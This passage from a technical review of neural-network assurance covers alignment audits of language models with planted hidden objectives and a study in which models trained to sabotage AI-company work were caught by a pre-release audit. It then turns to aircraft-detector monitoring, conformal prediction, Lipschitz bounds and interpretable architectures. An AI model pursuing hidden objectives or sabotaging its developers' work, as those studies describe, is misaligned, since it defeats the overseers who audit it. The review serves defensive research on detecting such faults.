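This probably explains a more favourable result from the previous year. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI investigators repeated the search for the hidden objective that Marks and colleagues had planted in a model. They succeeded largely because they had access to the model's features and a tool for searching its training data. The model had also learned from documents, and such tools help most with models of that kind. Even then, a single investigator found the objective in only 13% of attempts.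 Combining the findings of many investigators raised this to 42%. Anthropic had used the same task to develop the investigators, so both rates may be lower on a new task.

A newer method looks for a planted objective in the reconstruction error itself. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) starts from an atlas, a set of features shared by several reference models. It subtracts the part of a new model's activation h that these features can explain:

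r = h − Dz

Here z is the activity of the shared features, and the decoder D maps it to the new model's activations. The remainder r should contain whatever is specific to the new model, and a separate SAE splits it into features.

The test used two models and three conspicuous objectives, including advertising for a fictional dessert. The features the method found were 5 to 22 times as active on answers that showed the objective as on ordinary answers. Suppressing them while the model wrote its answer cut the measured expression of the objectives from 1.000 to 0.000. Suppressing them only while it read the prompt had no effect, even at four times the strength.

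That is unusually clean causal evidence, but the task was easier than a real audit. The transcripts came from prompts chosen to bring out each objective and from matched prompts that did not bring it out. An auditor who can write such prompts already knows roughly what is wrong.

### What a clean audit leaves open

An audit can provide strong evidence of a fault. If inhibiting a feature reliably changes what a model does in the tested scenarios, the feature matters in those scenarios, even if its label is wrong. Anthropic's question "Did our audit catch everything?" is harder to answer.

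In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's ordinary pre-release audit, which studies behaviour instead of activations. They trained three models to sabotage work at the company, without training them to conceal it. An automated agent tested these models and two harmless ones, producing about 2,100 transcripts. A human auditor then had two hours to classify the models and got all five right. The agent alone identified only one saboteur, because its summaries left out the evidence in individual transcripts.

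The audit caught all three saboteurs, but three is a small sample. By the same 95% calculation as for tests without failures, the result is compatible with a detection rate as low as 37%. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that the result also applies only to models that sabotage openly.

If the detection rate p were known, a clean audit would have a definite value. Let q be the probability of a fault before the audit, and suppose that the audit never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability is

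q(1 − p) / (1 − qp)

If q is 10%, it falls to 4.5% when p is 58%, the best rate in the large benchmark, but only to 9.1% when p is 10%, which is almost no reduction.

Experiments with planted faults measure p only for such faults. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that these may be easier to find, because the narrow training that plants them changes a small, interpretable part of a model's activations, while a fault that develops during ordinary training may be more diffuse. Nobody has measured p for faults that develop during ordinary training. A developer can therefore report what an audit found and how thoroughly people searched, but cannot use a clean result to set a limit on the probability that a serious fault remains.

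## An aircraft detector monitored while it runs

An audit before release cannot rule out every fault, so engineers may also check a network while it runs. A camera system that looks for other aircraft needs such checks because nobody can list the safe values for a pixel or the correct output for every possible image of the sky. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean studied such a system from July 2020 to May 2021. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the system and how its parts could fail.

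### The detector and its operating limits

TCAS, the collision warning system on large aircraft, works only if the other aircraft carries compatible equipment, which many gliders and drones do not. Daedalean's detector is meant to supplement such systems and needs only a camera:

1. The camera takes a 12-megapixel image.
2. Conventional software adjusts the image and cuts it into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels.
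3. A neural network draws a box around each aircraft in a tile and gives its category, such as "rotorcraft", with a confidence between 0 and 1.
4. A conventional tracking program links the boxes from successive images into tracks. About once a second, it reports each aircraft's position, size and time to collision.

Cima and colleagues deliberately limited machine learning to the third step, because the conventional parts are easier to analyse.

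The operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work, covers daytime flight in good visibility, from an hour after sunrise to an hour before sunset. The aircraft must be at least 300 feet above the ground. It may pitch up to 30° and roll up to 60° in either direction. The system must monitor an area 220° wide and 66° high.

These limits are easy to check in flight, but they do not fully determine how hard it is to detect an aircraft in an image. A distant helicopter can occupy one pixel out of 12 million, and a dark one can disappear against a dark background on a clear day.

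### From single images to tracks

The tracker starts a tentative track when the network first detects an object and confirms the track only after further detections. If the network then misses the object in a few images, the tracker estimates where it should be. It deletes a track that gets no more detections.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network misses an aircraft in 20% of images, and that the tracker confirms a track after three detections in five images. If errors are independent from one image to the next, the tracker confirms 94% of aircraft within the first five images, and the network misses an aircraft in all five only about once in 3,000 sequences. If a false detection appears at a given place in 1% of images, it appears there in three of five images, enough to confirm a false track, only about once in 100,000 sequences.

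Now suppose the network misses every image of one aircraft in five, perhaps because few of its training images showed that type of aircraft against snow. The error rate per image is still 20%, but the tracker never reports those aircraft.

Cima and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of error. Some are isolated, and changing a single pixel might correct them. Others occur because a situation is intrinsically hard or the network had little training data for it, and these tend to persist from one image to the next. Common tracking methods assume that errors average zero and are uncorrelated over time, so persistent errors violate these assumptions. An average over all test images can hide such errors, so engineers have to look for them by testing separate groups of images.

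### The pilot as a fallback

The study considers using the detector either to advise a pilot or to supply detections to a fully autonomous aircraft. The table shows how severe Cima and colleagues consider a complete loss of the function in each case.

| Failure | Advice to a pilot | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Reported, no aircraft on a collision course | Minor | Minor |
| Reported, aircraft on a collision course | Minor | Hazardous |
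| Unreported, no aircraft on a collision course | Major | Hazardous |
| Unreported, aircraft on a collision course | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

The ratings are lower with a pilot because the pilot can still look out of the window. They depend on the stated assumption that crews stay as alert as they would be without the system, which is doubtful because people tend to rely on equipment that usually works. AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from an American pilots' association, tells readers that the camera scans "more accurately and efficiently than you ever could", which does not encourage them to keep looking.

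PilotEye is the commercial version for aeroplanes, which Daedalean developed with the American avionics company Avidyne. Its approval has repeatedly slipped. In July 2022, Avidyne expected certification in 2023 (Thurber, 2022, *Avidyne Moving Ahead with AI Avionics*). By June 2025, the expected date was the end of that year, and AIN (2025) reported that PilotEye and a helicopter version were both to be certified at level C, the level for software whose failure would be major. The study rates two failures of the advisory system as hazardous: an unreported loss of the function, and wrong guidance that the crew does not detect. That rating normally calls for level B. Level C may be justified because both failures are hazardous only when another aircraft is on a collision course, but the public version of the study omits the fault trees and the assignment of levels as confidential.

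The product had passed two of four audits by regulators when AOPA described it later in 2025. In January 2026, Destinus (2026), a European maker of drones and cruise missiles, announced that it had bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. It said civil work would continue but put Daedalean's former chief executive in charge of military programmes. Destinus calls Daedalean's technology "certified" in the announcement but does not name a certificate.

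Daedalean fixes the network before installation, so it does not learn in flight. The same input always produces the same output, and AOPA concludes from this that the system is always predictable. But a camera almost never takes the same picture twice, so repeatable outputs are not enough to predict what the network will do with a new picture.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Test results apply to new images only if those images come from the same range of conditions as the test images. Engineers call an input from outside that range out of distribution. Cima and colleagues propose several ways to detect one in flight:

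- Compare the flight with the stated operating limits, such as altitude and time of day.
- Measure brightness, contrast and texture, both for the whole image and for parts of it, since the sun may blind only one corner.
- Train a second network, an autoencoder, to compress images into a short list of numbers and rebuild them. If it rebuilds an image badly, the image probably differs from those it learned from.

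The first two checks are easy to understand but detect only differences that somebody anticipated. The autoencoder can detect others, but it is a learned component whose own errors need measuring. A tile contains 786,432 colour values, and any shorter description of it loses information, so an unusual image can have an ordinary short description, although an unusual description does indicate an unusual image.

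Correcting an image before the check can hide the problem. Software can brighten a very dark image to a normal average brightness, but it cannot restore details the camera did not record.

The checks must also very rarely reject normal tiles. Covering one image from this camera takes 54 tiles. If a monitor wrongly rejects one normal tile in a thousand and the system processes one image a second, it raises about 194 false alarms an hour. For one false alarm in ten hours, the monitor may reject only about one normal tile in two million. Engineers can achieve that by making the monitor more tolerant, but it will then accept more unfamiliar images.

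### Why confidence is a poor guide

It might seem simpler to use the network's own confidence and reject any output below some limit. Most classifiers calculate confidence with the softmax function, which turns a score vᵢ for each category into a number between 0 and 1:

pᵢ = e^vᵢ / Σ e^vⱼ

Scores of 6, 2 and 1 for three categories give the first a confidence of 97.6%. The confidence depends only on the differences between the scores. It does not measure how closely the image resembles the training images, so a strange object can get a high confidence if one category scores much higher than the others.

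Cima and colleagues show a network labelling a traffic cone as a helicopter. It had learned from pictures of the Robinson R66, whose rotor stands on a roughly cone-shaped part. High confidence in that label would have meant only that the cone looked more like a helicopter than like any other class, including the empty background.

Confidence can mislead even on familiar images. A network is calibrated if

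P(correct | confidence = p) = p

so that, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Cima and colleagues cite a 2005 study that found neural networks usually well calibrated and a 2017 study that found this was no longer true of larger networks trained with newer methods.

Engineers can often correct this after training. One simple method is to divide all the scores by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a separate set of labelled images. Dividing the scores in the example by 2 lowers the confidence from 97.6% to 82.1%. The ranking of the categories stays the same, so the network makes as many mistakes as before.

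The correction is valid only for images like the ones used to choose the constant. A constant chosen using images from clear days may leave the network overconfident in haze. Calibration therefore needs a separate check for unfamiliar inputs.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, gives a range of possible answers instead of a single confidence. It treats the network as a black box and needs no retraining. Suppose that engineers want a margin around the detector's estimate of an aircraft's position that is too small at most 5% of the time:

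1. They collect 999 images that the network has not learned from, each with an aircraft whose position they know.
2. For each image, they calculate a score, here the distance in pixels between the estimated and the true position.
3. They sort the scores and take the 950th smallest as the threshold. Say it is 6 pixels.
4. For each new image, the system reports a circle with a radius of 6 pixels around the estimate.

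With n scores and an allowed error rate of α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here k is 1,000 × 0.95 = 950.

The guarantee requires the new score and the 999 old ones to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 scores is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. Any rank of 950 or lower puts it at or below the threshold, so the probability that it doesn't exceed the threshold is at least 950/1,000, or 95%. Given exchangeability, the guarantee holds for any network and any distribution of errors, but a bad network gets a larger circle.

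The same method works for categories if the score is 1 minus the confidence in the correct category. With a threshold of 0.85, the system reports every category with a confidence of at least 0.15. If "fixed-wing" and "rotorcraft" each get 0.45, it reports both, and the avoidance system can prepare for either.

The guarantee fails when conditions change. Suppose position errors follow an exponential distribution with an average of 2 pixels, so 95% of errors are below about 6 pixels. If haze doubles the average error to 4 pixels, coverage drops from 95% to 78%. The system still draws the same circle, and the method does not detect that it has become too small. Engineers need labelled images from the new conditions to calculate a new threshold.

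Video creates a similar problem even in steady weather. If all 999 images come from a few encounters, the scores within each encounter are similar, and the next encounter may be quite different. Taking one image from each of 999 encounters would be better, but it is much more expensive.

The 95% is also an average over all conditions. If 2% of images are taken facing the sun and the circle is too small in every one of them, coverage can still be 95% overall if it is about 97% in the other images. The method also draws no circle around an aircraft that the network fails to detect, and missing an aircraft is the more dangerous error.

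The method needs enormous amounts of data to support very low error rates, just as ordinary testing does. With 999 scores, it gives a finite margin only for error rates of one in a thousand or higher. For a rate of one in a billion, engineers would need almost a billion labelled images.

### Handing control to a simpler system

If a monitor finds that the network is unreliable, something else has to take over. In a safety-bag architecture, a simple and trusted monitor watches a complex component and can hand control to a conventional fallback. An American standard, ASTM F3269, describes a version for aircraft under the name "run-time assurance". Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, consider how to add AI to an industrial plant or vehicle that already has a conventional controller. They keep the old controller as the fallback and list three claims that must hold if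 no separate safety function exists:

1. The monitor detects that the system has left its defined bounds and hands over control before it becomes unsafe.
2. The old controller can avoid an unsafe state from the point where it takes over.
3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

A car approaching a stationary obstacle shows what these claims involve. If the car travels at speed v, the brakes take τ seconds to respond and then slow the car at a rate b, it needs a distance of

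d = vτ + v²/(2b)

to stop. At 20 metres per second, with a response time of half a second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, that is 10 + 40 = 50 metres. The monitor must therefore hand over when the obstacle is at least 50 metres away.

The first claim fails if the monitor measures the distance wrongly. The second fails on a wet road where the brakes can decelerate the car at only 3 metres per second squared, because the car then needs 77 metres to stop. The third could fail if the AI overloads a computer that also runs the brakes.

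All three claims are about parts that engineers can analyse by conventional methods. Since none is about the AI, it can be of any size and can even keep learning in use. This is a large advantage over SCANN, Kurd and Kelly's engine controller, in which every adjustment had to satisfy limits inside the network.

The case is easier still if the plant has an independent safety function, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. A bad AI then causes unnecessary shutdowns instead of accidents. As long as the monitor and the old controller do not interfere with the safety function, they only have to keep those shutdowns rare.

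Some monitors need a more gradual measure of danger than a fixed distance. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) studies an unmanned aircraft that taxis using a camera and a network of about 100 layers. Its model uses the network's successive estimates and how the aircraft moves to calculate the probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline. A monitor could hand over control when this probability falls too low.

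The calculated probability of being close enough to the centreline can be high even when the model has no useful information. The model divides the runway's width into nine zones, seven of them within 2 metres of the centreline. When its observations are unlike the data used to build it, the model is designed to treat all nine zones as equally likely. The probability of being close enough is then 7/9, or 78%. If the model instead treated every position across a 30-metre-wide runway as equally likely, the probability would be 13%. The limit for handing over therefore has to account for how the runway is divided into zones.

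### Whether safety can come from outside the network

Winther and Fredriksen favour such architectures because they think that making the AI itself safe reduces its value. They argue that developers need to understand or control the inside of the AI, because Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini, showed that testing alone cannot justify very high confidence. Developers can choose a simpler type of AI, restrict what it learns, or check its outputs against rules. Simpler types can do less, and restrictions on learning have to be cautious, so they may exclude the best solutions. Checking outputs leaves the AI the most freedom, but the monitor rejects any output it does not recognise as acceptable, even one better than a conventional program could produce.

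Winther and Fredriksen conclude that engineers should first look for a design in which safety does not depend on the AI. In a car, they would use AI for smooth cruise control but leave collision avoidance to radar or laser sensors with simple rules.

The argument is persuasive for control tasks such as setting the vane angle in Kurd and Kelly's engine, where a separate limiter might have been enough. But the objection to output rules also partly applies to the safety bag. In the braking example, the AI might have detected a clear lane and planned to steer round the obstacle from 45 metres away. The monitor would still brake at 50 metres, because its formula does not include steering. Winther and Fredriksen reduce this loss by monitoring the state of the system instead of each output, so that the monitor intervenes as late as possible. The AI can then take any action that keeps the system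 within the bounds, but it still cannot use a good solution outside them.

Perception is harder to monitor. The braking formula needs the distance to the obstacle, which perception has to supply. If the detector misses an aircraft, a monitor can catch the error only if it can detect aircraft itself. Cima and colleagues make this objection to monitors in general. A monitor that can recognise the faults of a complex system may have to be just as complex, in which case engineers might do better to put the extra complexity into the system itself.

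A second sensor can check the camera only where that sensor works. The monitor could require TCAS to confirm each aircraft that the camera finds, but it would then discard the gliders and drones that the camera was installed to detect. If it accepted a warning from either source, it would keep those detections but still have no check on aircraft that only the camera could see. A second camera would help if a lens broke but would probably fail in the same haze. Radar would be more independent, but it would add weight and use more power. *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025) gives the weight of Daedalean's whole system as 4.5 kilograms, and an extra radar could easily weigh more than that.

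The fallback is also a problem, because an aeroplane in flight cannot brake to a stop the way a car usually can. Even a taxiing aeroplane may be in danger if it stops on an active runway. Cima and colleagues add that switching between controllers can create new faults. Their most basic objection is that even a perfect monitor would only report that the detector had failed, and the aircraft would still need some way to find the traffic.

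They therefore want the network, the tracker and the check for unfamiliar inputs to meet a high assurance level together, and they don't want that level lowered because the system also has a monitor. Daedalean had a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it sells the network, but EASA's specialists signed it too. Meeting that level requires strong evidence about the network, which Winther and Fredriksen hoped to avoid having to produce.

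Winther and Fredriksen accept that AI is sometimes the only realistic option, for example in autonomous driving. They acknowledge that developers are "stuck" if such an AI performs a safety function and nobody can provide enough assurance for it. The aircraft detector avoids this problem when a pilot is on board, because the pilot can still search the sky. An autonomous aircraft would need another sensor that can find the same traffic, or much better evidence about the network.

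## Modern networks restricted by design

If no monitor can detect a network's errors, the evidence for its safety has to come from the network itself. Kurd and Kelly got such evidence for their engine controller, SCANN, by limiting what it could learn. Later researchers have restricted networks without writing rules for particular inputs. Some limit how fast the outputs can change, which gives a mathematical guarantee. Others try to make networks easier to understand, either by making them identify familiar concepts before producing an output or by removing most of their connections.

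### A limit on sensitivity

A network has a Lipschitz constant of L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input:

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖₂

F(x) is the list of scores for all the classes. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* how this turns a lead in the scores into a certificate. If the top score leads the next by m, no change to the image smaller than

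R = m/(L√2)

can alter the answer. Suppose that L is 1 and a photograph scores 1.5 for "cat" and 1.0 for "dog", so m is 0.5. The smallest change to the scores that produces a tie lowers "cat" by 0.25 and raises "dog" by 0.25. In the L₂ norm, that is a change of √(0.25² + 0.25²), or about 0.35. The scores cannot move further than the image does, so an attacker has to change the image by at least 0.35.

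This certificate takes a single run of the network. Randomised smoothing usually takes 100,000 runs and still has a small chance of giving a wrong certificate.

Every ordinary ReLU network has a Lipschitz constant, but it is usually unknown. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper limit, which is often far too high. With 20 layers of constant 2, the product is about a million, and a lead of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.000007. A large lead alone is weak evidence of robustness. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network's lead of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 photograph disappears within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with a constant of 1 has a certified radius of 0.24 for the same image.

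### How layers keep the bound

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. ReLU satisfies this. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Designers therefore often use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. For example, the matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) turns (3, 4) into (−1.4, 4.8), and both have length 5.

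An ordinary training step would spoil this property. Researchers prevent that in several ways:

- A penalty, ‖WᵀW − I‖², is zero only if the matrix W is orthogonal. In practice W ends up close to orthogonal but not exactly so, and the strict bound is lost.
- A fixed formula turns freely adjustable numbers θ into an orthogonal matrix, such as W = exp(θ − θᵀ). For a two-by-two matrix the result is always a rotation, so training can change only the angle.
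- The training program starts with an orthogonal matrix and multiplies it by a small rotation at every step.

The penalty is a form of modified training, while the formula and the rotation steps are constrained learning.

*LipNeXt*, which reports the best results so far, uses rotation steps. Calculating each rotation exactly would be slow, so the program approximates it and resets every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the data. The network also has to combine information from neighbouring pixels. Ordinary image networks use weighted sums for this, but *LipNeXt* proves that such a sum, applied to a single channel, preserves all lengths only if it just shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign. The network therefore shifts part of its data by one position in each direction. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

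A bounded network can still have tiny leads, which would make its certificates correct but useless. The loss therefore has to reward large leads. A simple version is

max(0, √2·ε − m)

where m is the lead of the correct class. For a radius of 0.14, the loss reaches zero once the correct class leads by 0.2.

### What the bound costs

The table gives LipNeXt's best results. The training data for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 included synthetic images. The last column repeats the accuracy of the best ordinary networks.

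| Images | Radius (L₂) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy of best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.14 | 63.6% | 55.2% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 91% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 91% |

The bound reduces accuracy moderately for ten classes and severely for a thousand. The table somewhat overstates the reduction, because the best ordinary networks were trained on many more photographs. A fairer comparison is with ResNet-50, an ordinary design from 2015 that reaches about 76% accuracy when trained on ImageNet alone. It has about 25 million parameters, whereas the LipNeXt networks in the ImageNet rows have 2 billion. Even compared with ResNet-50, the bound reduces accuracy by at least 19 percentage points.

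On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt improved on BRONet, the strongest design of 2025, by 3.4 percentage points at a radius of 0.14 and 1.3 points at 0.42. BRONet had certified 78.3% and 54.5% of images at those radii with the same kind of synthetic data. On ImageNet at a radius of 1.0, LipNeXt reached a certified accuracy of 22.4%, up from 14.2% for an earlier network, but it is about 40 times larger than that network. Encouragingly, increasing size now helps, whereas earlier designs soon stopped improving as they grew.

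Smoothing still certifies far more ImageNet photographs, with Carlini and colleagues' system reaching 54.3% at a radius of 1.0. An engineer who needs an answer in milliseconds may prefer the bounded network, even though it misclassifies more than half of ordinary photographs.

It is unclear how much of this loss is unavoidable. Brau and colleagues review proofs that suitably designed bounded networks can approximate any function with a constant of 1, although the proofs cover only networks with a single output. This suggests that the designs rule out few functions beyond those they are meant to. Some of the loss may therefore come from training methods and a shortage of data. On CIFAR-10, doubling the training set adds about five points of certified accuracy, so continued gains would soon require very large datasets.

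The bound also rules out standard attention, which multiplies parts of the input by each other. A product such as x² has a slope of 2x, which grows without limit. Researchers have designed bounded substitutes, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of other image networks. For text, a numerical change of 0.1 has no meaning. Elias Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead certified a text classifier in 2025 against up to a given number of edits to its input.

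Like a verifier's proofs, these certificates are vulnerable to rounding and bugs. Tobler and colleagues used formal methods to check a certification program and found exploitable faults in the published code of an earlier method. In one demonstration, the earlier code certified a network on 98.42% of MNIST images at a radius of 1.58, although many adversarial examples existed within that radius. A common way of estimating L approaches the true value from below, which makes the certified radii too large. If the true constant is 1 and the estimate is 0.8, a lead of 0.5 gives a radius of 0.44 instead of 0.35. LipNeXt trains with low-precision arithmetic to save time, so its guarantee depends on rounding throughout the process as well as in the final calculation.

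### Concepts before the answer

A concept bottleneck model is meant to let a doctor see why a network gave a diagnosis, which a low Lipschitz constant does not do. One part of the network predicts concepts that people have named, and another predicts the answer from those concepts.

Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested the idea on 36,369 knee X-rays and on photographs of 200 bird species. The X-ray network predicted ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs, and then the severity of arthritis. The bird network predicted 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then the species. People had labelled the concepts as well as the answers, and training minimised a combined loss:

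ℓ(answer) + λ·ℓ(concepts)

The best bottleneck model identified about 80% of the birds correctly, compared with about 82% for an ordinary network of the same design. When Koh and colleagues trained the two parts separately, accuracy dropped to 76%. On the X-rays, the bottleneck model did no worse than the ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.42 compared with 0.44.

A user can also correct the concepts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network calculates severity as twice the bone-spur score plus twice the joint-narrowing score. It scores spurs at 0.1 and narrowing at 0.5, so the severity is 1.2. If a radiologist who can see spurs changes the first score to 1, the severity rises to 3. In Koh and colleagues' tests, replacing two of the ten X-ray findings with their recorded values reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

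If the answer really comes from the concepts, this looks like a good basis for a safety case, because an engineer could link each concept to a requirement and test it separately.

### Concepts that carry hidden information

A concept score can contain more information than its name suggests. For example, a bird network might give "black wings" a score of 0.91 for every crow and 0.97 for every raven. Both scores correctly mean "yes", but the part of the network that predicts the species can use the difference to tell the birds apart. Researchers call this leakage. A user who sets the score to 1 removes that information, and *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that correcting concepts in a leaky model may lower its accuracy.

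The same paper defines leakage as accuracy beyond the best achievable from the true concepts. If the true concepts allow at most 80% accuracy and a model reaches 85%, the extra five points must come from something else. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is hard to detect because it does not directly affect performance. Ordinary testing may even favour a leaky model.

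Evidence that this happens in practice appeared soon after the original method. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu et al., 2021) found from attribution maps that a network can predict a concept accurately without relying only on the relevant features. Such maps can mislead, but *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a more direct test. It retrains networks after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so that the label "black wings" is no longer related to the bird in the image. A network that used only the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The paper's new design showed no sign of leakage. An existing design that needs no human concept labels leaked strongly, because its final part takes continuous concept scores as input.

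*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to round every concept's value to 0 (no) or 1 (yes) before predicting the answer. The crow and the raven then both get 1. But if the list of concepts is too short to separate the two species, the network can no longer tell them apart.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful because real concept lists nearly always omit something important. For example, a network that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales cannot do well on the remaining concepts alone. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes allowing the extra information but also training the network to answer well when all its concepts have their true values, so that correcting its concepts should still help.

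This defence of leakage is convincing where the goal is accuracy and useful corrections, but less convincing for assurance. An engineer wants to claim that a diagnosis depends only on ten clinical findings, and with leakage that claim is false. The leaked information could include a hospital's side marker, the same shortcut that DeGrave and colleagues found in ordinary networks. Espinosa Zarlenga considers the worry about shortcuts legitimate but replies that it applies to all deep networks. That is true, but a restriction that doesn't remove the problem loses much of its value for a safety case.

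The bottleneck is only partly a constraint. The architecture limits how many values reach the final part of the network, but the meaning of those values depends on the concept loss, which is a form of modified training.

### Language models with few connections

Nobody can list all the concepts a language model needs, but its connections can be restricted. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code while holding most weights at zero. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, this method tries to simplify the model itself.

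After every training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero. It begins with all the weights and gradually keeps fewer. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remains.

To find out whether this helped, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible next tokens, such as closing text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as many units as they could while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token. They fixed each removed unit at its average activity. The remaining units and connections are the circuit for that task. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same general level of performance.

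The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections, and works as follows:

1. One unit becomes active at any opening quotation mark.
2. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. At the end of the text, attention uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second.
4. The sign of that value determines which mark the model outputs.

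Removing these few units from the complete model severely harmed its performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

Another circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens to determine whether a list of lists needs two closing brackets. Two brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among a hundred give 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is valuable evidence for assurance because the researchers predicted a failure from the mechanism before they observed it. But they needed about a day for each of the three circuits they studied by hand, and they had chosen those circuits because they looked simple.

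Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable ones. Larger models with the same number of non-zero weights were more capable and easier to interpret, but the team struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, reports the same limit a year later. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses models with 416 million weights to predict steps in computer-checked proofs. Even the sparsest of these models have about 42 million non-zero weights, a tenth of the total.

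A limit on the number of connections also excludes no particular dangerous output. It can only help people find out what the model does.

### How far to trust the small circuits

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits. But the circuit search also succeeded on a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 units reached more than 95% accuracy on this task, compared with about ten units for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". The search can therefore assemble a circuit for a task the model never learned.

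In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". The two names in the search data always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by following the first name or by reversing the gender of the second. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely when both names had the same gender, so an auditor who trusted one would have mispredicted the full model, which still got 81% of those sentences right.

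Drori attributes the problem to the search method rather than to sparse training itself. Drori also changed the method by setting removed units to zero instead of their average activity. This made the circuits smaller but perhaps less faithful, which may account for part of the problem.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights rather than circuits. They removed one weight, recorded which predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight mattered. They then tested the rule on new text. They found reliable rules for 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. This is a large improvement, but at least 85% of the non-zero weights in each sparse model still had no reliable rule, so tracing every weight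 to a requirement is still far off.

Restricting activity may reduce a network's efficiency less than restricting weights does. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main processing block to be active for any token. A language model described each neuron from examples and then used the description to predict where else the neuron would be active. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The restricted model needed eight times as many of these neurons to match that loss. This penalty is much smaller than the one for sparse weights, but nobody has shown that it stays small in larger models.

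### Rudin's argument and the replies

Whether such drawbacks are acceptable depends on the alternative. Cynthia Rudin objected to explaining opaque models, arguing that any explanation simpler than the model must sometimes be wrong. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a user cannot tell whether the present case belongs to the other 10%.

Rudin rejected the common objection that models people can follow directly are less accurate, calling it a myth for many problems, especially those with structured data, where each input already has a meaning. The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS. Rudin's general argument is that a dataset often allows many different models with nearly the same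 accuracy, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. In other words, the lowest loss within the restricted set C is often close to the lowest loss within Θ.

For tables of meaningful measurements, the evidence supports Rudin. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues predicted deaths from pneumonia with a model that adds up separate curves for each measurement and for some pairs of them. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, a much less transparent method. The curves also showed that the model treated asthma as a sign of lower risk, because patients with asthma had gone straight to intensive care and survived more often. Doctors could recognise this dangerous rule in the curves and remove it.

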